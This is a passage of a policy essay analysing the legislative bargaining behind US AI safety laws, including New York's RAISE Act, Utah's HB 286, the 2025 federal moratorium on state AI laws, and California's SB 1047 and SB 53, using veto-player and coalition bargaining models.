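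In exchange, the Senate limits what the bill may contain. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. If the chair upholds the objection, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. A reconciliation bill could probably include money for a federal office that tests AI models, or a tax on large computing facilities. It couldn't include a duty to publish a safety plan, a power to suspend a model or a plain preemption clause. Fines for breaking a safety rule would bring in some revenue, but that revenue would be incidental to the rule.

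Legislators sometimes get around this by making a policy a condition of spending. In 2025, Senate Republicans tried to put a pause on state AI laws into a reconciliation bill by tying it to federal broadband money. Advocates could try the same with safety rules, for example by offering grants only to states that require audits, but the rules would apply to developers only in states that took the money. Reconciliation would let Democrats in 2027 pass a bill without the four missing senators, but it wouldn't protect the bill from the president's veto.

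### New York's RAISE Act

Advocates sometimes hope that a very large majority will deter a veto, since an executive gains little from a veto that legislators can override. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a good test because its majority was about as large as a contested bill is likely to get. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the votes of 12 June 2025 as 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. An override in New York takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 assembly members. The bill passed with 16 more votes than that in the Senate and 19 more in the Assembly.

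The legislature could have enacted the bill without Governor Kathy Hochul, so on paper she was not a veto player, but she still got most of the bill rewritten.

New York governors often bargain through chapter amendments. The governor signs a bill as passed, and in return legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill that changes it. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), Hochul has asked for such changes to roughly one in seven bills that reached her, more than any previous governor.

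The RAISE Act reached Governor Hochul on 9 December, and she had until 20 December to act. Her opening proposal replaced the whole text with the wording of SB 53, the lighter law California had passed that autumn. Lapowsky quotes a source who described her message as "Take it or leave it," but the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won several points back after a stalemate, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The table compares the three versions, taking the final terms from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

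| | Bill as passed | Hochul's opening proposal | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
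| What triggers a report | Evidence of an increased risk of harm | An incident that has definitely happened | A reasonable belief that an incident has happened |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most serious loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models, the only part of the bill that could have kept one off the market. Basing coverage on revenue instead of computing costs also exempts companies that have raised large sums and trained powerful models but don't yet sell much. The sponsors did keep the 72-hour deadline and gained an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Every three months, large developers must also send that office a summary of any catastrophic risk they have found in their internal use of models. Bores argued that the result proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

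The sponsors had an override majority but still gave up a lot, likely because the June vote counted everyone who liked the bill or saw no harm in it, while an override would have asked Democrats to humiliate a governor of their own party. The Senate's vote on the weaker version the following January supports this reading. FastDemocracy (2026) records one senator against it, and the strong text had also drawn a single no. Nearly all senators were willing to vote for either version, so neither tally shows how many would have fought to keep the stronger provisions.

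Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, so the legislature could have kept the release ban and the larger fines by not voting on the changes it had promised. MultiState notes that no rule obliges legislators to keep such a promise but that none have dared to break one. One bill in seven goes through the same kind of bargain, so leaders who broke their promise on the RAISE Act could expect trouble over the others. Hochul's leverage probably came less from her power to veto this bill than from her power to veto later ones.

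Tsebelis leaves this kind of deal across issues out of his theory, and the deal also reversed the roles he expects. The legislature wrote the first text, but the governor acted last and made the offer that the sponsors had to answer.

This case supports only a weak claim about deterrence. The size of the majority may be one reason Hochul didn't veto the bill, and it may also have helped the sponsors win back the 72-hour deadline. But Hochul had other reasons to sign, since she wanted to present New York as "setting the national standard", and a single case can't show which reasons mattered. Even many cases would be hard to interpret, because there is no record when an executive decides against a veto for fear of an override. The stronger claim, that an override majority protects a bill's text, is false in this case. A New York sponsor who already has the 32 senators needed for a majority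 should hesitate to weaken a bill to reach 42, because the governor may ask for the same concessions again, and more, after the vote.

The case is also a reason for caution about the state elections of November 2026, which may have raised some advocates' hopes. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats flipped six governorships and took full control of six more states. But Hochul, Gounardes and Bores are all Democrats, and Hochul still required concessions before she signed. Krehbiel's model also predicts gridlock under one-party government whenever the people whose votes matter disagree.

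### Utah's HB 286

In Utah, all the main figures were Republicans. Doug Fiefia's bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. It required safety plans, incident reports and child protection plans. These duties were modest compared with those in the bill that New York's legislature had passed, and the Utah bill did not ban releasing a model.

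HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent, but that is weak evidence of support in the whole legislature. A bill also needs 15 votes in Utah's 29-member Senate, whose members don't sit on House committees, and HB 286 never reached a vote there.

The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader, on 12 February 2026, before the bill died in the Senate. The office said it considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. The president has no formal say over a Utah law, so the White House was not a veto player by Tsebelis's definition, but it wrote to someone with influence over what the Senate votes on. Krehbiel's model leaves out that role because it assumes that any bill can come to a vote. In a real chamber, a leader can defeat a bill by declining to schedule it, however many supporters it has.

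Some senators may have disliked the bill, but they also had reason to take the White House seriously. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order, issued shortly before Hochul signed, that aimed to weaken state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. A Utah senator could see a risk to the state in passing HB 286, whether or not anyone mentioned it.

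Hochul disliked the RAISE Act as passed, but she would sign some version of it, and the sponsors could bargain over how far the text would move. By calling HB 286 unfixable, the White House indicated that no amendment would satisfy it. That puts the White House at 0 on the line from 0 to 100, where an opponent prefers no law to any law. The claim could have been a bargaining position, but if it was sincere, neither further concessions, which would have weakened the bill, nor more allies in the House would have removed the objection. Fiefia needed 15 senators, including a leader, who were prepared to pass the bill over the administration's protest.

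He has since won a seat in that chamber. In the Republican primary on 23 June he beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Other issues may have decided the race, but the White House's opposition to his bill evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him. Other Utah senators may notice that if he brings the bill back.

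## What a pivotal holdout can demand

The White House called HB 286 unfixable, so the bill's sponsor, Fiefia, had nothing to offer in exchange for its support. Most holdouts do say what they want in return. How much they can get depends on whether the bill would fail without them and whether the sponsor can find the missing vote elsewhere.

### How often a member is pivotal

A member is pivotal when the other yes voters would lose without that member's vote and win with it. On the invented committee, this happens when exactly two other members vote yes.

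The count is less obvious when players control different numbers of votes. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure it in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their method, players join a coalition one at a time, and the player who turns it from losing to winning is pivotal for that order. A player's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that player is pivotal.

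Take a 100-seat chamber in which party A has 50 seats, party B has 49 and party C has one. A bill needs 51 votes.

| Order of joining | Votes after each party joins | Pivotal party |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four orders of six, so its index is two-thirds. B and C each get one-sixth, although B has 49 times as many seats as C. If C now wins one seat from A, the parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats, and any two of them make a majority. Each party then has an index of one-third, which is twice C's previous index and half of A's.

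The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, which suits a study of voting rules better than a study of one bill. On an actual bill, the strongest supporters join first and the strongest opponents never join, so the pivotal member is usually someone in between, and identifying that member requires a head count.

### The price of two votes

In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), David Baron and John Ferejohn worked out how much such a member can demand. Suppose the committee of five is again dividing $100 million of road money. The chair picks a member at random to propose a division, and the committee votes on it without amendments. This repeats until a majority approves a proposal. There is no discounting, so the money is worth as much later as it is now.

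Before each draw, the five members are in identical positions, so each expects $20 million on average. Anyone who votes a proposal down can expect that amount from the next round, and will therefore accept $20 million now. If the chair picks Adams to propose, he offers $20 million each to two colleagues, keeps $60 million and gives the other two nothing. This is consistent with the $20 million average, because each member has a one-in-five chance of proposing and getting $60 million, and a two-in-five chance of being a partner and getting $20 million, which comes to 12 + 8 = 20.

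The winning coalition has three members, as Riker predicted, but Adams gets 60 and each partner gets 20, instead of 33.3 each. Baker can't ask for 30, because Adams would turn to Dunn, who will take 20. Each partner is pivotal once the vote begins, but by then they have agreed to a share that competition between them kept low. If each failed round cut the value of the money by a fifth, a partner would accept only 16 and Adams would keep 68.

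This result assumes that members ignore how others behaved in earlier rounds, but real legislators remember. Baron and Ferejohn showed that if five or more patient members can punish one another for past offers, almost any division can be stable. When Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer (2003) had volunteers play the game in a laboratory, most groups moved toward coalitions of three if amendments weren't allowed. Proposers took more than their partners, but considerably less than the theory predicts.

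### Why amendments can enlarge a coalition

Baron and Ferejohn also studied an open rule. After Adams makes his proposal, the chair picks one of the other four, who can call for a vote or offer an amendment. If that member offers an amendment, the committee chooses between the two versions, and the winner becomes the proposal for the next round.

A member who gets nothing from Adams's proposal will amend it. If Adams gives a share to two of the other four members, there is a 50% chance that the next speaker is one he left out. Including three lowers the chance to 25%, and including all four removes it. The extra partners protect his proposal from amendment, even though he doesn't need their votes to pass it.

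Whether a proposer should pay for the protection of including everyone depends on how much of the prize delay destroys. Suppose three members are dividing a prize of 100 and Adams is the proposer. If each extra round halves the prize's value, he can pay both colleagues 25 and keep 50 for certain, whereas paying only one gets him about 42 on average. If delay destroys nothing, paying both leaves him 33, and paying only one gets him 40 on average. He should pay both only if a round of delay destroys more than about 27% of the prize. In a large legislature there are more people to pay, so proposers have less reason to include everyone.

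### A vote with no substitute

Both versions of the game assume that one member's vote is as easy to get as another's, but in many legislative fights only one or two undecided members would ever vote yes. Suppose Adams and Baker support a bill and need a third vote. Adams would give up as much as $30 million in road money to pass it, and Cruz would need at least $2 million to make up for the trouble a yes vote would cause at home. If nobody else would consider voting yes, the price could be anywhere from $2 million to $30 million, so Cruz has reason to hold out for more. If Dunn would vote yes for $5 million, Cruz can't get more than that.

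So Adams gains from Dunn's availability even if he never uses Dunn's vote, but he has to keep both Dunn and Cruz interested. If he signs up Dunn and insults Cruz, he is back to a coalition of exactly three, and Dunn can demand more. Any member of a coalition that size can do the same. If Baker sees Cruz get 18 and then demands 15, the total is 33 and the bill fails, although Adams would gladly have met either demand alone.

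With a fourth supporter, no single member can defeat the coalition by leaving, but two who act together still can. If Cruz and Dunn agree to vote the same way, Adams needs the pair as much as he needed Cruz alone.

A holdout's threat to vote no also has to be believable. On the scale from weak rules to strict ones, Cruz's position is 40, and Cruz prefers a bill at 60 to no law. If Adams refuses to bargain over that bill, Cruz would be worse off voting it down. Holdouts therefore do better when they have an alternative, as a fight in the US Senate showed in 2025.

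### The moratorium reaches the Senate

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reconciliation bill mostly about taxes and spending. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. One switch would have defeated it, so each of the 215 was pivotal. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted no. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told The Spokesman-Review that "a lot of members didn't even know it was in there." Greene could have demanded a great deal in return for her vote if she had known about the clause before casting it.

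Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee (and is not the Cruz of the invented committee), made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money to get it past the Byrd rule. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), a statement from Cantwell, put the money at stake at $42 billion. Senator Cruz later tied the condition to $500 million in new funds, but Cantwell argued that the Commerce Secretary could still use it to threaten a state's whole grant.

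Republicans held 53 seats, and the bill needed 50 votes plus the vice president's. Removing the moratorium from the bill required an amendment with 51 votes, because a tied amendment fails unless the vice president supports it. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky, both Republicans, had publicly opposed the moratorium since June. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined them in voting to remove it, the amendment would have 49 votes.

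### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was also unhappy. Her state had passed a law in 2024 that protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and she had worked for years on children's online safety. On 29 June she and Senator Cruz announced a compromise. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten, and it would exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

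The exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law restricting what a chatbot may say to children burdens the chatbot, so a company could argue in court that the exemption didn't apply. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell called it "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation". The committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes more criticism, including a statement from more than 130 organisations.

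Blackburn gave up the deal on the evening of 30 June. In a statement that Axios (2025) published, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should first pass a federal privacy law and her own Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms responsible for preventing certain harms to children.

Blackburn then went to Cantwell and proposed a joint amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them. With Hawley and Paul, that made at least four Republicans, enough to bring the other 47 votes to 51. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise, the public count would have stopped at 50, and the moratorium would probably have survived.

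Senator Cruz hadn't given up. The Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart* quotes him telling a reporter, "The night is young". He needed to win back only one of the four, so in principle Hawley, Paul or Collins could have replaced Blackburn. But Hawley and Paul had spent weeks attacking the moratorium, and Collins had just put her name to an amendment against it. Winning over any of them would have been difficult, and he had only a few hours left.

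The Senate's procedure also helped Blackburn. Once debate on a reconciliation bill ends, senators can keep offering amendments and voting on them, much as under Baron and Ferejohn's open rule. This let Blackburn oppose the moratorium without opposing the rest of the bill. If the Senate had allowed no amendments, she would have had to choose between accepting the moratorium and defeating her party's tax cuts.

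Early on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. The Senate then passed the whole bill 51 to 50, with Blackburn voting for it and the vice president breaking the tie.

### What the holdout gained

Blackburn began with a ten-year moratorium, got an offer of five years with exemptions, and ended with no moratorium. She did better by leaving the deal than by keeping it because both sides needed her vote, Senator Cruz to hold the opponents to 50 and Cantwell to reach 51. Their competition for it let her demand more. Cantwell could also make a better offer without giving anything up, since she wanted the whole moratorium gone anyway.

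More than a year after the vote, Blackburn was still trying to pass the law she had asked for, the Kids Online Safety Act. Senator Cruz offered his support for it in 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and Duball (2026) describes reports of a July meeting at the White House where President Trump, Blackburn and Cruz discussed an AI package containing the act. Cruz's support may have had nothing to do with the moratorium, because a version of the act had already passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in 2024. But he had learned that he would need to satisfy Blackburn first if he wanted to try preemption again.

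### Why the last vote was 99 to 1

The margin was wide because senators knew how the vote would end. Once 51 were ready to remove the moratorium, the rest could not save it. A Republican who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and given a future opponent material for an ad accusing them of siding with technology companies against children. The other 48 votes were surplus, and neither Cantwell nor Blackburn had to make concessions to get them.

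Senator Cruz voted to remove the clause he had written, but in September, according to Biometric Update, he vowed to bring the moratorium back. So at least one of the 99 senators who voted for removal favoured the moratorium, and the tally doesn't show how many others did. The count of 30 June, when the outcome seemed to depend on one senator, is a better measure of the fight. That count is still uncertain because it includes only Republicans who had spoken publicly, and others may have had private doubts.

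Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes one originator of the moratorium idea calling its defeat "a major turning point in U.S. technology policy". The newsletter agreed, but added that preemption with no federal rules to replace state law had got further than many of its supporters expected. An advocate who remembered only the 99 votes against the moratorium would have been badly prepared for the renewed push for preemption that autumn.

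### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the armed forces. President Trump publicly urged Congress to adopt a single federal standard.

The defence bill was an attractive vehicle for preemption because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to be blamed for stopping it. Leaders from both chambers settle the final text in private, and members then vote on it with little chance to amend it, which is close to Baron and Ferejohn's first game. An opponent of preemption couldn't have repeated Blackburn's move and would have had to vote against the entire bill.

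The defence bill needed 60 senators to end debate because it isn't a reconciliation bill, so the 53 Republicans had to find at least seven Democrats. Some Republicans also objected to preemption, as did the 36 attorneys general who appealed to Congress. The bill's managers had little reason to risk a delay over a subject unrelated to the armed forces. In early December Scalise said that preemption would not go into the bill and that Republicans would look for another place to put it.

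Nobody published a vote count, so the pivotal member can't be identified, and there may not have been just one. A bill that has to pass puts pressure on everyone, including the leaders who want to add something to it. The leaders could threaten to blame opponents for blocking military pay, but the opponents could answer that the leaders only had to remove the clause. The president then issued an executive order on 11 December, which needed no votes in Congress but left state AI laws in force unless a court struck them down.

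### The Senate talks of 2026

The next attempt combined preemption with federal safety duties. In late July 2026, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Senator Cruz was the third negotiator on the bill. By September, insiders considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, according to Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

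Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a draft that would have given developers a "duty of care" to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Reuters' later *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

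Cantwell was not one of the three negotiators, although the bill fell within her committee's field. In January she had called a federal standard "an important thing to do", provided it struck the right balance with state consumer laws (Nextgov, *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard*, 2026). In March she told AI & Tech Brief that she was "committed" to developing one (*Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). But on 9 September she posted her concerns about the draft on X. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described this as part of a wider disagreement over how far the law should go.

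The negotiators didn't need her vote, since seven of the 47 Democrats would have been enough to end debate. But her influence went beyond her own vote, because senators who don't follow AI closely may defer to their party's senior member on the committee. If her objection led 20 other Democrats to oppose the bill, finding seven supporters would become much harder.

At the end of September, the talks were stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator Cruz as saying that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Cantwell was one reason among several. The House had only one week in session before the election and the Senate had three. President Trump had suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, so senators were being asked to make concessions for a bill that might never become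 law. AI companies may also have slowed the talks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* reports that objections from Anthropic had put an earlier agreement on hold. The company reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and opposed giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to obtain injunctions. This account deserves little weight because it relays unnamed sources from another outlet.

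Another possible reason comes from Baron and Ferejohn's model, in which members vote for a proposal only if it offers them at least as much as they expect to get by waiting. In September, Democrats could expect to do better in January, because they would write the next draft themselves if they won the Senate. Whether or not any senator reasoned this way, Republicans would have had to offer more in September than in the spring to get the same Democratic votes.

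Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a narrow bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems. Unanimous consent saves weeks of floor time, but a single objection blocks it. Every senator is pivotal because no one else's support can replace a holdout's consent, so the procedure works only for bills that no senator strongly opposes.

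### How the talks stand

On 7 October Cantwell published her own framework. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six points, including federal standards for frontier models, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, independent audits, and mandatory reports of safety incidents. The framework left the penalties open. A committee aide said that enforcement would emerge from discussions "as we bring on others", which leaves Cantwell something to bargain with.

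Four weeks later Democrats won the Senate. Cantwell, who had objected to someone else's draft, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again, so she will probably write the next first draft. She will need four of the 44 Republicans to end debate. Senator Cruz has said he hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He also wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls the "patchwork" of state laws. Cantwell wouldn't have to meet his terms if four other Republicans would settle for less, but it isn't clear that four would.

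John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has already tried holding out. He withheld his endorsement in the contest for Senate Democratic leader while calling for a "day one plan" on AI and a special committee to handle it. Chuck Schumer was the favourite and probably didn't need his support. Schumer's spokeswoman promised an ambitious AI agenda, which required little of Schumer, and he won on 1 December without saying where he stood on the separate proposal for a joint House-Senate committee, Lau and colleagues report.

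The president is much harder to replace than any senator, since the alternative to his signature is an override in both chambers. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats could align their proposals with the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March, which asked for measures on child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property and censorship. Some of those could be added to a bill without weakening its rules on catastrophic risk, although Daniels doubted that Democrats could do this and still satisfy their own voters. The framework also called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which again points to preemption. Associated Press reported that, as of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state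 ones.

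## Changing a bill to win AI developers: SB 1047 and SB 53

Unlike the senators who held out over preemption, AI developers have no votes to withhold, yet California State Senator Scott Wiener rewrote two frontier AI bills partly to satisfy them. Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

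### The July text of SB 1047

Wiener had amended SB 1047 seven times before the version of 3 July 2024. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. The developer couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from an AI system acting with little human oversight, or comparably severe harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to find out whether customers planned to train a model of that size.

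The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

Much of the developers' criticism concerned enforcement. The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to collect compliance reports, write guidance and update the computing threshold each year. The attorney general could have sued over any violation, whether or not it had hurt anyone, for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. A senior officer would also have had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied.

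The July text also set a demanding standard for the safety plan, which had to give "reasonable assurance" that a company following it would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. Suppose a developer runs the best tests available and they find nothing, but everyone in the field knows that the tests are poor. The developer has been careful, but its results don't offer much assurance, so under the July text it might have had to wait for better tests.

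### Anthropic's list

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered Wiener a deal. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the bill's final committee, Assembly Appropriations, Anthropic (2024) listed six main changes to the bill and nine smaller ones. Anthropic promised to support the bill if the committee made all of them, but said it "may or may not" do so if the committee made only some.

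The company argued that nobody yet knows which precautions prevent an AI catastrophe, so a state agency could easily prescribe the wrong ones. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and the company found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. It proposed relying on deterrence instead. Developers would choose what went into their plans, but they would have to publish them and be honest about them. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

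Deterrence is weaker against catastrophic risks because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a catastrophe would already bankrupt the company, the threat of owing even more gives it no further reason to be careful.

The committee released the bill with major amendments on 15 August. The table compares the July text, Anthropic's requests, and the version the California Legislature passed two weeks later.

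| Subject | July text | Anthropic's request | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division | No division; a nine-member board, with an existing agency doing the main tasks |
| Fines on developers | For any violation | Before harm, only for lacking or ignoring a plan, lying about it, or creating an imminent catastrophic risk | Mainly for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
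| Court orders | Only after harm or an imminent threat; could include shutdown or deletion | The same limits as for fines; secure storage instead of deletion | No such limit in the text; no mention of shutdown or deletion |
| Standard of care | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care, judged partly by the quality of the plan | Reasonable care, judged partly by the quality of the plan |
| Annual certificate | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury | A signed statement without the perjury clause |
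| Outside audits | Every year from 2028 | No request | Every year from 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Checks on computing customers | Required | Removed | Required |
| Uniform price lists for AI models and computing | Required | Removed | Removed |

The amended bill was more lenient on fines than Anthropic had asked for. The company had been willing to let the state penalise a developer for having no plan or for ignoring the one it had. Under the bill as passed, the attorney general could generally seek a court order making such a developer comply, but couldn't fine it unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

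However, the amendments allowed court orders in more cases by dropping the July text's requirement of harm or an imminent threat. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, notes that California courts grant such orders only to prevent irreparable injury, which is a high bar. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, so he had reason to present the changes as mild. He credits the changes to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, so Anthropic probably wasn't the only one asking for them.

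Two changes made the bill stricter. Audits would start two years earlier, under binding rules for auditors. Developers would also have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some passages blacked out, instead of sending them to a state office.

Wiener made about half the changes Anthropic had asked for, and the company gave the bill partial support. On 21 August it wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain of this. It didn't ask him to sign the bill, and it described what it still disliked, including the court orders, the 72-hour deadline and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse.

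### The developers who stayed opposed

In the summer, before the August amendments, Google opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, Meta had "concerns" and IBM fully opposed it, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. After the amendments, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI had joined them. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) names only two cautious supporters from the industry, Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer.

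Microsoft's position was less clear. One of its lobbyists told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral but would prefer a national law. But Microsoft, Google and Meta had each sent lawmakers a lengthy letter about the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

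OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted a "clear federal framework" and warned that California's bill would slow innovation and drive away talent. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

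If Wiener was right about that, OpenAI objected to the bill because it was a state law, and no amendment could have removed that objection. Two days later, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. An opponent who means this is at 0 on the scale from weak rules to strict ones, where the White House put itself on Utah's HB 286. Anthropic had offered terms for its support, but most of the industry had not, so Wiener could not have expected the August amendments to win those other companies over.

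The sponsor also had critics in his own party. In a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" in its structure.

### The votes

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to Tech Policy Press. That was seven more votes than the bill needed to pass and six fewer than an override of a veto would need. The roll call on FastDemocracy shows that Rivas voted yes despite the letter from Washington, as did Wicks. The Senate approved the amended text the next day.

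It is hard to tell whether the concessions won any of those votes. The Senate had already passed an earlier version with only one vote against, but legislators often pass a bill in its first chamber expecting the second to change it. The amendments probably mattered most in Wicks's committee, which could have stopped the bill, though nobody knows what it would have done with the July text.

Anthropic's approval is a less likely cause than the amendments, because the company gave it six days after the committee acted and addressed it to the governor.

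### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Wiener had to guess what Newsom would sign. In August a spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (2024) only that the governor would judge the bill "on its merits" if it reached him. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 with a message explaining why, rather than bargaining over the text as Hochul later did in New York.

In that message Newsom (2024) made two main objections. The first was that the bill picked out models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. The second was that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the model was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

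He also rejected arguments opponents had relied on. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. But he said any framework had to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

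In the August amendments, Wiener made concessions on perjury, the standard of care and fines, but Newsom's objections mentioned none of these. The concessions also left his objection about model size unanswered. The one amendment that touched on size made the problem worse by Newsom's reasoning, because it exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on modifying an existing model. Anthropic, however, had counted the focus on expensive models among the bill's merits because it spared smaller companies.

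Newsom's veto message gave only the reasons he was willing to make public. It opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and concern for the industry may have influenced him more than the argument about small models. We can use SB 53 to test this explanation.

### The expert report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts. Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led a working group that published its report in June 2025.

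The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the group's recommendations that mattered for the bill. The group recommended that companies disclose what they know about their models' risks, and compared this with tobacco, where manufacturers had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, having outsiders evaluate models independently, and protecting whistleblowers even when the danger they report breaks no existing law.

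The group also warned legislators against using a company's size to decide which developers to cover, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model. It recommended that any numerical threshold be easy to revise.

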